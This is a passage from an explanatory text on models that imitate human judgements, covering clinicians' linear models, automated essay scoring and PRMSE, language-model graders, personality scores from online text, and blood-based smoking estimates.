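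The regression still left about 21% of the variance in the average unexplained (1 − 0.89²). Nearly all of this must have been non-linear judgement that the clinicians shared, and some of it was valid. The model discarded this judgement and had almost no random error to remove, so in the equation the gain from consistency falls to 0.036 and the loss rises to 0.052.

Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them does. But pooling takes more work, because every clinician has to rate every patient, whereas a model needs a clinician's ratings only once, when it is built. The most valid model of a single clinician reached 0.43, easily beating the average, but nobody could have known which clinician to model without the patients' diagnoses. The clinicians whose judgements were most linear were no more accurate than the others, and models of clinicians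 who differed from the group were either much better or much worse than the average.

### Do the clinician's weights matter?

The usual explanation for these results was that a regression extracts the sound principles that a judge applies inconsistently. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave this explanation in 1971 but took it back in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to build linear models with random weights, 10,000 for each task. They fixed the direction of each variable in advance, so that a higher value should predict a higher outcome, and drew the size of its weight at random.

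*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the average validities for five tasks. In the second and third, students predicted the first-year grades of psychology graduate students in Illinois. The fourth compares an admissions committee's ratings with the faculty's later opinions of the students. In the fifth, people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula. The optimal weights come from a regression on the outcomes themselves.

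| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

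The random models matched or beat the judges in all five tasks, and in three they also beat the models of the judges. Models with equal weights beat both the judges and the models of the judges in every task. According to Dawes, this is because the exact weights make little difference once their signs are right. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y still correlates at 0.80 with 2X + Y. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93.

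The random models are as consistent as the models of the judges, so their success does not contradict the lens model equation, and inconsistency still lowers the judge's validity. But the comparison casts doubt on how much of the model's validity comes from the particular judge. Some of it must, because the regression has to learn the direction of each weight from the ratings, and weights with random directions would have an average validity of zero. But anyone who already knows the directions can get a similar result without collecting ratings.

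Goldberg's data also show that weights sometimes matter a good deal. The models of individual clinicians had an average validity of 0.31, but they ranged from 0.16, much lower than the 0.34 that equal weights reached, to 0.43, much higher. The choice of variables matters too. An earlier formula of Goldberg's gives equal weight to five of the MMPI scales, adding three and subtracting two, and ignores the other six. Its validity is 0.44, almost as high as that of the best possible regression.

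On average, then, most of the gain over the judge comes from using any consistent weighted sum whose weights have the right signs. In the tasks about students, the judges' own weights reduced accuracy. The model of the Illinois judges reached 0.50, while equal weights reached 0.60, so the model had learned the judges' systematic mistakes about which information matters.

### How large the gain is across studies

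Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the theory with results from many studies. He concluded that modelling a judge improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can safely use such a model when they have no data on outcomes. He also compared these models with equal-weight models, but did not specify general conditions under which either is more accurate. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed 11 comparisons between experts' forecasts and those of models of the experts. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

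*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The judges' mean validity was 0.55, and their linear models' was 0.64. The models' advantage over the judges was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Experts made more use of valid information that the linear models missed (mean C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices).

These figures probably make the models look better than they are. Many of the papers did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, and under the equation the judge then cannot outperform the model. Most of the tasks were also laboratory exercises, where experimenters had often constructed the outcome as a weighted sum of the cues. The gain was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the models' validity from the equation, and they acknowledge that only a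 test on new cases can establish it.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies in which the judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks, the models' mean gain over the judges was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. In their list of individual results, the model did better than the judges in 35 tasks, worse in 11 and the same to two decimal places in six.

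After correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate a gain of 0.23 for a subset of 44 tasks. A user should not expect to observe a gain that large, because the estimate assumes better measurements. In the corrected results, experts gained more than novices (0.22 versus 0.17), so it remains unclear whose judgements benefit most.

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment than any of the older studies. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, they asked 1,440 Americans to estimate average monthly high temperatures in cities around the world. Models of these estimates were more accurate than the estimates themselves. The improvement was greatest for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the participants knew least and some may have forgotten that the seasons are reversed. Each person estimated temperatures for only one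 city in each of three groups, so a model that pools many people's estimates probably benefits from averaging as well as from consistency.

### When modelling a judge fails

According to the lens model equation, a judge with positive validity can beat the linear model only by knowing something valid that the model cannot represent. The largest losses in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, from 0.14 to 0.19, come from a study in which judges estimated patients' IQ from summaries of Rorschach inkblot tests. The equation implies that the judges, who were clinicians and students, used the summaries in valid ways that a weighted sum of the ten cues did not capture.

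Rescaling a model's inputs can sometimes make it more accurate than the person it imitates. Dawes discusses a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Yet one ratio alone, of assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the average officer or model did.

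A model also fails when the judgements it imitates have little validity. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a number of features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, so a model of them could not be expected to do better. But the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival in a regression fitted to survival itself. The doctors saw the relevant signs but combined them badly, and a model of their overall ratings would learn the same bad combination.

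A model can match experts' judgments closely and still inherit their errors. Armstrong describes a study from 1917 in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the harvest. A model of their ratings agreed with them closely but had only a small correlation with the yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had a correlation of −0.03 with assaults. A model of the psychiatrists would also predict more violence from patients who seemed suspicious.

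Armstrong warns that greater consistency can make judgements worse if the judge relies on invalid cues. For example, some journal reviewers are biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings would be better off with unreliable reviewers, because consistent ones would reject their papers every time. In the lens model equation, this corresponds to a negative G, which means that the judge's weighted cues correlate negatively with the truth. Removing the random error then makes the judgements' correlation with the truth more negative.

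## Automated essay scoring

An essay-scoring engine imitates examination markers as Goldberg's regressions imitated clinicians, but on a much larger scale. In 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and each answered two essay questions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, has to recruit, train, certify and monitor the people who mark those essays. An engine that reproduces their marks is cheaper and faster.

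### How an engine learns to mark

*Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) describes how the first version of e-rater, ETS's scoring engine, worked. Developers normally collected at least 250 human-marked essays on one question. Software could extract 50 to 60 features from each essay, such as the number of subordinate clauses, cue phrases like "in conclusion", and how closely the vocabulary resembled that of highly marked essays. A linear regression then picked the 8 to 12 features that best predicted the marks. To score a new essay, e-rater added up its weighted features and rounded the result to a whole mark.

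Goldberg's clinicians and the models of their judgments used the same 11 test scores. Essay raters read the whole text, but e-rater uses only the features it computes from the text, so its scores can't reflect anything in the essay that those features don't measure.

The second version of e-rater used a fixed set of ten features. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, explain that regression had selected different features for different questions, and sometimes weighted the same feature positively for one question and negatively for another. They regarded this as a threat to validity. When they replaced the fitted weights with one set of average weights for all ten testing programmes they studied, e-rater agreed with raters about as well as before. This matches Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little once their signs are right. Developers of the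 GRE built a scoring model from five sample essays, using a tool that lets people choose the weights.

### Why agreement with a rater is not enough

Developers usually compare an engine's agreement with a human rater to the agreement between two human raters. On GRE essays, Powers and colleagues found that two human raters gave exactly the same mark 68% of the time and were within one mark of each other 99% of the time. E-rater and a human rater gave the same mark 48% of the time and were within one mark 94% of the time. Agreement within one mark is a lenient measure, because two people choosing marks at random on a six-point scale would reach it 44% of the time.

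High agreement between an engine and human raters would not establish that the engine's scores are valid either. Powers and colleagues point out that both could be responding to something irrelevant to good writing. Perelman likewise argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that replicating human marks is not enough to justify automated scoring.

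Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, make agreement one of five kinds of evidence. The others are:

- whether the engine's capabilities fit the purpose of the test
- how its scores relate to independent measures
- whether they generalise across tasks and versions of the test
- what effects they have on test takers, including particular groups of them

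Bennett and Bejar (1997) argued in *Validity and Automated Scoring* that scoring cannot be judged apart from the rest of the assessment, because the construct definition, the tasks, the writing interface and the reporting of results all affect one another. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, give the example of test takers whose essays suffer because they spend time and attention working out unfamiliar software. Even if the raters mark perfectly, their marks then partly reflect familiarity with the software, and an engine trained on those marks learns from the same contaminated essays.

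Bennett and colleagues begin with the validity of the human marks. They ask whether the marking guide covers the whole construct, and whether raters take shortcuts such as avoiding extreme marks or judging essays by length. They would also prefer to compare a scoring engine with the average mark of several experts working under ideal conditions, because a single hurried mark is a poor standard.

### How noisy raters hide a good engine

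Raters often disagree. In one widely used collection of essays, the correlation between two raters ranges from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the question. A perfect scoring engine would correlate with a rater more strongly than a second rater does, because the second rater's scores contain random error and the engine's would not. If two raters correlate at 0.65, a perfect engine would correlate with each of them at √0.65 ≈ 0.81. Attali and Burstein mistakenly argue that no scoring method, even a perfectly reliable one, could exceed the correlation between two raters.

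Real engines have exceeded the supposed limit. In a 1997 study that Powers and colleagues cite, Petersen found that raters' scores for trainee teachers' essays typically correlated at 0.65 with one another and at 0.72 with an engine's scores. After correction for attenuation, the engine's scores correlate at about 0.72/0.81 = 0.89 with the essays' *true scores*, compared with 0.81 for a single rater's scores.

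An essay's true score is the average mark it would get from an unlimited number of raters. The name is misleading because averaging does not remove a bias that all raters share, so in the earlier notation the true score is T + B rather than T.

### Measuring an engine against the true score

The *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE) measures how well an engine predicts true scores:

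PRMSE = 1 − (engine's average squared distance from the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

A perfect engine has a PRMSE of 1. An engine that gives every essay the average mark has a PRMSE of 0.

Nobody can observe a true score, but a testing programme can estimate both quantities if two raters independently mark some of the essays. Suppose the raters give the same mark to three in every ten of these essays and differ by one mark on the other seven. Suppose also that marks have a variance of 1.00 and that the mean squared difference between the engine's marks and a single rater's marks is 0.48.

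1. The raters' average squared difference is 0.7. The true score cancels out when one mark is subtracted from the other, which leaves the errors of two raters. The variance of one rater's error is therefore half of 0.7, or 0.35.
2. The variance of the true scores is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65.
3. The engine cannot predict a rater's random error, so this error adds 0.35 to its squared distance from the marks. Its squared distance from the true scores is 0.48 − 0.35 = 0.13.
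4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.13/0.65 = 0.80.

Without the correction, the engine would seem to explain only 52% of the variance in marks.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE on simulated data so that they would know the true scores. They simulated 10,000 essays, 25 scoring engines and four groups of 50 raters. The average correlations between raters within the groups were 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. One engine explained 80% of the variance in true scores. Its scores were the same whichever group it was compared with, but their correlation with the average of two raters rose from 0.69 in the group that agreed least to 0.86 in the group that agreed most. The share of variance the engine appeared to explain rose from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

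Developers often try to account for noisy raters by subtracting the engine's agreement with a rater from the raters' agreement with each other. When Loukina and colleagues tested different engines against different groups of raters, this method ranked some nearly perfect engines below mediocre ones, while proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) ranked the engines correctly.

Estimating PRMSE reliably takes many double-marked essays. With 100 double-marked essays and the raters who agreed least, estimates for a single engine spanned a range of about 1.0, and some came out near 1.6, which is impossible for a true PRMSE. With 1,000 essays, the range fell to 0.24 for these raters and 0.06 for those who agreed most. The range depended on the number of double-marked essays rather than their share of the total. Loukina and colleagues recommend double-marking at least 1,000 essays, chosen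 at random, though 500 might be enough if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65.

Because PRMSE uses squared error, it also penalises scores that are too spread out. The worst simulated engines had a PRMSE of about 0 but still correlated at 0.71 with the true scores.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated raters made only random errors. If real raters all favour long essays, the preference is part of the true score, and an engine that copies it gets a higher PRMSE. PRMSE therefore measures how closely an engine matches the raters once their random error is removed.

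### Other essays, coursework and grades

A second essay by the same student allows a test that goes slightly beyond agreement with raters on a single essay. Attali and Burstein examined almost 2,000 American school students who had written on two different questions. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average marks of two raters correlated at 0.58. After correction for unreliability, the correlation between e-rater's scores and the raters' marks was 0.97.

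These figures imply that a single e-rater score correlates at 0.97 × √0.59 ≈ 0.75 with whatever raters consistently reward in a student's writing. The average of two raters' scores correlates with it at √0.58 ≈ 0.76, so e-rater measures it about as well as two raters do. However, what raters consistently reward includes any bias they bring to every essay.

Powers and colleagues used evidence from further away. They compared the GRE essay scores of some 700 to 900 people with their coursework, grades and own reports of their writing. These are the correlations for six of the nine indicators:

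| Indicator | One rater | Two raters | e-rater | One rater and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, marked by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| The same coursework, marked by professors | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Grades in main subject | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Own comparison with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
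| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

E-rater's scores correlated less strongly than a single human rater's with seven of the nine indicators. All the correlations are low, partly because the indicators are unreliable. Two pieces of coursework, for example, had a combined reliability of 0.57. Correcting for this raises e-rater's correlation with the coursework marks from 0.24 to 0.32 and the single rater's from 0.31 to 0.41.

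The raters' lead was large when trained essay readers marked the coursework but almost disappeared when professors marked the same work. Trained readers may share habits with the GRE's raters, in which case their marks are not a fully independent criterion. But the professors' marks produced such low correlations that chance could also explain the narrower gap.

The study probably underestimates what e-rater could do, because e-rater was trained on only 101 to 149 essays per question. Powers and colleagues also suggest that e-rater's correlations were lower because it gave fewer extreme marks. That explanation is weaker, since stretching e-rater's scores to match the raters' spread would change the correlations only through rounding.

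Other comparisons are more favourable to engines. In Petersen's study, the engine's scores correlated at 0.47 with a separate writing test, 0.39 with a reading test and 0.30 with a mathematics test. The raters' marks correlated with the same tests at 0.45, 0.43 and 0.36. The engine's scores therefore distinguished writing from reading and mathematics slightly better than the raters' marks did. But the writing test consisted of editing and spotting errors, and an engine may be better at detecting errors than at judging an argument.

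In 1997, Landauer and colleagues reported an engine that clearly outperformed human raters. Its scores, based on a statistical analysis of which words occur together, correlated at 0.81 with a short-answer test on the essay's topic, compared with 0.70 for the raters' scores. This is evidence about knowledge of the topic, but not much evidence about writing ability. Sara Cushing Weigle later compared essay scores from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with indicators of writing ability from outside the test. The correlations were moderate and differed little between the automated engine e-rater and human raters.

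The results suggest that these engines were about as valid as one rater, or somewhat less so. They removed random error, as Goldberg's models did, but their features left out part of what raters saw.

Developers can also train an engine to predict a writer's marks on other essays. *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* (2011) discusses training e-rater to predict the marks a person would get for two essays on another version of the test. An engine trained this way is less likely to learn whatever made one essay unusually good or bad for its writer. It would still learn any bias that raters show on both versions.

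### What engines copied and what they added

Raters give longer essays higher marks, and some early engines used word count as a feature. The first e-rater did not, but other features can indirectly measure length. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) compared a version whose weights were chosen to best predict human marks with one that weighted all features equally. The equal-weights version was just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length. Much of the dependence on length therefore seems to come from the raters, because the weights were fitted to their marks.

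The engine adds its own error in scoring content and argument. ETS notes that a human rater can judge the quality of an argument and whether its claims are true. Barkaoui and Woodworth review the criticism that engines measure only part of writing ability, and cite a finding that content accounted for 1% to 6% of the variance in scores from a system based on e-rater. In the second version of e-rater, the two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question had 15% of the total weight on average. These features measure word choice, so they can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one that uses the same words.

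In 2001, Powers and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to submit essays that would trick e-rater into giving the wrong mark. According to a bibliography from the National Council of Teachers of English, human readers were within one mark of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater was within one mark of the readers on only 65%. It was more likely to mark too high than too low, and gave some of the essays its top mark of 6. Because the readers mostly agreed with each other, the discrepancy was chiefly e-rater's error. The 94% agreement on ordinary GRE essays did not reveal this weakness, because ordinary test takers had not been trying to fool a machine.

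Later versions of e-rater have separate filters that flag suspicious essays and withhold a score. But students can also change how they write without cheating. Bennett and colleagues ask whether students will use rare words and complicated sentences indiscriminately because they believe an engine rewards them. If so, those features will become worse evidence of good writing, even though the engine has not changed.

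Both of Attali's versions of e-rater reproduced the score differences that human raters found between TOEFL candidates from different countries. The scores alone cannot show whether those differences reflect real differences in English, which the engine should reproduce, or partly reflect the raters' bias, which it would then have reproduced too.

The choice of weights can also create a difference between groups of candidates that was not in the raters' marks. Attali and Burstein cite a finding that candidates from Asia scored higher than others on e-rater's measure of organisation and lower on grammar, usage and mechanics. A developer who gives more weight to grammar therefore lowers these candidates' scores relative to everyone else's, whether or not raters would have marked them lower.

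### Large language models as markers

Developers can now ask a large language model to mark an essay using a written guide and a few examples, without fitting a regression to hundreds of marks. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) evaluates graders of American schoolwork with both PRMSE and a conventional index of agreement. PRMSE suits these graders because it does not depend on how they arrive at their scores, although more than one person must still mark some of the schoolwork.

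The study's standard is that a grader's PRMSE should be sufficiently high and comparable to that of a second human rater. The comparison with a second rater is a weak test when raters disagree, because noise in the rater's raw marks greatly increases squared error. If two raters' marks correlate at 0.65, a second rater's PRMSE is only 0.46. A fixed minimum PRMSE would avoid this problem, but Casabianca and colleagues note in *PRMSE for Automated Scores* (2023) that the field has no widely accepted one.

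The older findings apply only partly to language models. If developers train a language model on raters' marks, it can average out their random errors and learn their shared biases, just as e-rater could. A model that works from instructions and a few examples can do much less of either. Its biases come mainly from its earlier training and the wording of the instructions, so comparing them with the raters' biases may not reveal their source. It may also give the same essay different marks on different runs, a source of random error that e-rater did not have.

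The objection about content also changes, because a language model processes the whole text and is no longer limited to counts of clauses and cue phrases. But this does not guarantee that the mark depends on the essay's argument. With e-rater, a critic could read the list of features and their weights and see what was missing. Bennett and colleagues consider such inspection necessary for a rigorous judgement of validity. They warn that scoring by large language models does not generally allow it, though combining the models with more interpretable measures may help. Developers can instead test a model's behaviour, for example by reversing the logic of an essay while keeping its length and vocabulary the same, and checking whether the mark falls.

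## Self-reports predicted from online text and from blood

In a self-report, people measure themselves, whereas clinicians and essay markers judge others. People know things about their own lives that no observer could, but they also forget, guess and try to make a good impression. A model that predicts their answers from other evidence might avoid some of these errors, or it might learn them from the answers in its training data.

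Researchers have trained models to predict personality questionnaire scores from online text and smoking histories from blood. The text-based scores for different personality traits correlate too strongly with one another and predict outcomes weakly, though adding them to a questionnaire sometimes improves its predictions slightly. The blood-based smoking scores predict death better than people's own reports do, but only part of that advantage comes from measuring smoking better.

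### Personality from Facebook Likes

Many personality questionnaires measure the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. Their models predicted the volunteers' scores from their Facebook Likes. The predictions correlated with the self-ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends.

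This comparison favours the model because the researchers fitted it to self-ratings and then measured accuracy against self-ratings. If someone rated themselves too favourably, a friend who judged them more realistically would score as less accurate than a model that had learned the flattering view.

Evidence from outside the questionnaire is more informative. Youyou and colleagues also compared how well scores from Likes, friends' ratings and self-ratings predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The scores from Likes predicted these outcomes better than friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the self-ratings used to train the models.

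Random error in the questionnaire can hardly explain this. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and no systematic error, a fidelity of 0.56 would mean that Likes explain about 39% of the variance in a trait (0.56²/0.8), far less than the 80% needed to beat the questionnaire. The model must therefore have avoided some systematic error in the self-ratings, or contained information about the outcomes that was unrelated to personality.

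Likes could easily supply such information. Suppose supporters of one political party describe themselves as slightly more conscientious than other people do. A model trained to predict conscientiousness scores from Likes would then give some weight to a Like of the party's Facebook page. Its scores would predict political attitudes better than the questionnaire does, without measuring conscientiousness any better. This is also a case of the invasive proxy paradox, since Likes reveal far more about a person than the questionnaire does, yet the model's output counts as a conscientiousness score only because the model was trained to predict the questionnaire's results.

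### The multitrait-multimethod test

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a score reflects the intended trait or the method of measuring it. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the scores with one another. With a questionnaire and a chatbot, the comparisons look like this:

| Scores compared | Trait | Method | Expected correlation |
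|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion from the questionnaire and extraversion from the chatbot | Same | Different | Highest |
| Extraversion and agreeableness, both from the chatbot | Different | Same | Lower |
| Extraversion from the questionnaire and agreeableness from the chatbot | Different | Different | Lowest |

If the chatbot's scores for extraversion and agreeableness correlate strongly even though the traits are largely separate, something about the method is probably affecting both scores. For example, both might depend on how much a person writes.

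Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, applied this reasoning to models that score people's typed answers to a chatbot. Their participants, 1,444 American undergraduates, completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and chatted with the chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. Fan and colleagues found the models' scores acceptably reliable. On average, the models' scores and the questionnaire scores for the same trait correlated at 0.48. But the models' scores for different traits correlated with one another at 0.35, so discriminant validity was relatively poor.

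Imitation can itself create this kind of overlap. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated traits, and each has the variances from the earlier engagement example: 1 for the trait, 0.25 for favourable answering and 0.42 for random error. The two scores share only favourable answering, so they correlate at 0.25/1.67 = 0.15.

Now suppose that people's writing can be used to predict 20% of the variance in each trait but 80% of the variance in favourable answering. The trait and favourable answering then each contribute 0.20 to the variance of a model's predictions. The predictions for the two traits therefore correlate at 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. Each model's fidelity is still √(0.40/1.67) = 0.49, about the same as in the chatbot study, so a developer who checked only fidelity would not notice that half the variance in both sets of predictions came from favourable answering.

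A language model that scores text from instructions alone is given no questionnaire answers, so it cannot learn this habit from them. One overall impression might still affect all its scores, as happened when language models rated symptoms of depression. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, tested such scoring on 130 students and 88 working adults after a chatbot had asked them how they behaved in particular situations at work. The language model's scores performed about as well as human raters' but again had limited discriminant validity. Sylvara and colleagues conclude that the method affected the scores more than the separate traits did. *Beyond Scales and Essays* reports a similar pattern for 189 people who took a chatbot interview and wrote short essays. The scores from both agreed well with questionnaires but separated the traits less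 clearly.

In *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview*, Liu (2023) used chatbot interviews with 1,043 employees to train one set of models to predict the employees' self-ratings and another to predict interviewers' ratings of them. The models of interviewers' ratings produced better scores overall. One possible reason is that interviewers judged employees by their answers, which the models also had as input, while employees rating themselves could draw on everything they remembered.

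The models separated the traits poorly when they used a person's whole interview. Discriminant validity was substantially higher when each model used only the answers to questions about its own trait, so much of the overlap between traits seems to come from scoring every trait from the same text. But with the narrower text, the evidence for reliability and convergent validity became mixed.

### What the scores add to a questionnaire

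A score has *incremental validity* if it improves a prediction that already uses another measure. To test this, Fan and colleagues obtained grades from the university registrar for 407 of the students and asked peers to rate how well each student had adjusted to college. The chatbot scores had low validity against these outside criteria, but in some analyses they improved predictions that already used the questionnaire. Sylvara and colleagues note that the gain in predicting academic performance remained after allowing for scores on the ACT, a college admissions test.

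One would expect a partial copy to have low validity. If the chatbot score's departures from the questionnaire were unrelated to grades, its correlation with grades would be 0.48 times the questionnaire's, and it would add nothing to the questionnaire's prediction of grades. For example, if the questionnaire's correlation with grades were 0.20, the chatbot score's would be about 0.10.

The improvement therefore means that some of the departures carried information about grades. The text may have corrected errors in the self-ratings. It may also have revealed effort or fluency in writing, which help students get good grades whatever their personality. Controlling for admissions-test scores does not rule out the second explanation, because those tests do not measure effort.

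Other studies found gains for other outcomes. In the study by Sylvara and colleagues, the scores improved predictions of *organisational citizenship*, meaning helpful behaviour that a job does not strictly require. In *Beyond Scales and Essays*, they improved predictions of how people rated their own health and job performance. Participants in both studies reported these outcomes themselves, which should have favoured the questionnaire, because people's answering habits affect both kinds of report. But the gains appeared for different outcomes in different studies, and testing five traits against several outcomes will produce some gains by chance.

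The evidence is weaker when other people supply the outcomes. Liu applied the trained models to 74 managers and compared the scores with supervisors' ratings of the managers' work. Scores from whole interviews had practically no validity against these ratings, and scores from trait-specific answers had little. However, with 74 people a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a modest relationship.

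A model can avoid one of the questionnaire's systematic errors and still have limited validity. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* examined 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro. People's wish to look good affected the chatbot's scores less than it affected scores on a traditional test. But the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes, and they had good validity for only some traits, particularly extraversion and conscientiousness.

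### Smoking history from blood

Smoking leaves chemical traces in the blood whether or not people report it. One such trace is a change in *DNA methylation*, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which can change how active a gene is without changing its sequence. Smoking alters methylation at particular sites. Many return to normal after a person quits, but some remain altered for decades.

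Lu, Quach and colleagues (2019), in *DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, used these traces to predict how much people said they had smoked. They measured smoking in *pack-years*, the number of packs smoked a day multiplied by the number of years. They trained their model, which combines 172 methylation sites, on 1,731 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. In 625 other participants, its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with reported pack-years.

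In these 625 people, the model's estimates were more significantly associated with time to death (P = 0.000085) than the reports were (P = 0.0021). The difference was larger in InCHIANTI, an Italian study, where the P values were 0.00053 for the estimates and 0.18 for the reports.

P values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. But the model and the self-reports were both tested within each study, so we can compare how many standard errors each association lies from zero. In Framingham, the figure is about 3.9 for the model and 3.1 for the self-reports. In InCHIANTI, it is about 3.5 for the model and 1.3 for the self-reports. If the two measures correlate at 0.66 in both studies, a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily produce the gap in Framingham but would seldom produce the one in InCHIANTI.

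Corley, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Epigenetic signatures of smoking associate with cognitive function, brain structure*, used a similar model, a methylation score that other researchers had trained to predict pack-years. They followed 895 Scots from about age 70 for 14 years, during which 224 died. The score correlated with the participants' reported pack-years at 0.69.

Corley and colleagues report *hazard ratios*, the factors by which the death rate is multiplied for each one-unit increase in a predictor. The hazard ratio was 1.28 for reported pack-years (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.40) and 1.59 for the methylation score (1.42 to 1.79). They do not state the units, but one unit is presumably about one standard deviation, because a ratio of 1.28 per pack-year would implausibly give someone with 20 pack-years about 140 times the death rate of a non-smoker.

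When Corley and colleagues put the methylation score and smoking status (never, former or current) into the same model, the score's hazard ratio fell to 1.33 but remained significant. The hazard ratio for current versus never smokers fell from 3.94 to 1.41. The blood-based score therefore contained most of the information about the risk of death that smoking status provided.

The averages for the three groups suggest why the score predicted death better than the pack-years it imitates:

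| | Never smoked | Former smokers | Current smokers | How far former smokers are from "never" to "current" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reported pack-years | 0 | 27.5 | 45.0 | 61% |
| Average methylation score | 3.08 | 3.71 | 5.48 | 26% |
| Died within 14 years | 17.2% | 26.7% | 51.0% | 28% |

Pack-years place former smokers closer to current smokers, because cigarettes smoked decades ago count as much as recent ones. The methylation score places them much closer to people who never smoked, as do their death rates. This is probably partly because the model was trained on 3,444 people who were all either current smokers or had never smoked, so it could learn the marks of current smoking without matching the pack-year totals of people who had quit.

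Whether the score is more valid than the reports therefore depends on the construct. It seems to measure former smokers' lifetime cigarette consumption less accurately than the reports do, but to predict their remaining risk of death better.

Among the other outcomes, reported pack-years explained more of the variance than the methylation score did in lung function (14.2% against 13.3%) and physical quality of life (4.4% against 1.7%). Much of the damage that smoking does to the lungs is permanent, so a measure of lifetime smoking may suit lung function better. People reported both their smoking and their quality of life, so their answering habits may have strengthened the correlation between the two. The methylation score explained more of the variance in processing speed (3.0% against 2.0%) and total brain volume (4.0% against 2.4%).

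### Deaths among people who never smoked

Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons why their model predicts death better than reported pack-years do. People may report their smoking inaccurately, in which case the model is a better measure of smoking than their reports are. Or the model may detect how much damage smoking has done to a particular person, since some people are more sensitive to smoke than others. It would then be measuring harm from smoking, which is a different construct.

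Neither reason fully explains another of their findings. Among people who said they had never smoked, the model's estimate of pack-years still predicted death (P = 0.0000016). If these people told the truth, they all had zero pack-years, so every difference between their estimates was an error in measuring their smoking, yet these errors were related to how long they lived.

Some people may have concealed past smoking, and others may have breathed other people's smoke. Illness, pollution or diet might also affect the same methylation sites. The Scottish data give some support for an effect of diet, because the methylation score was still associated with diet after Corley and colleagues adjusted for smoking status. The model's better prediction of death is therefore not enough to show that it measures smoking better. A discriminant test would compare the model's estimates among people whose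 lack of exposure to smoke was well established.

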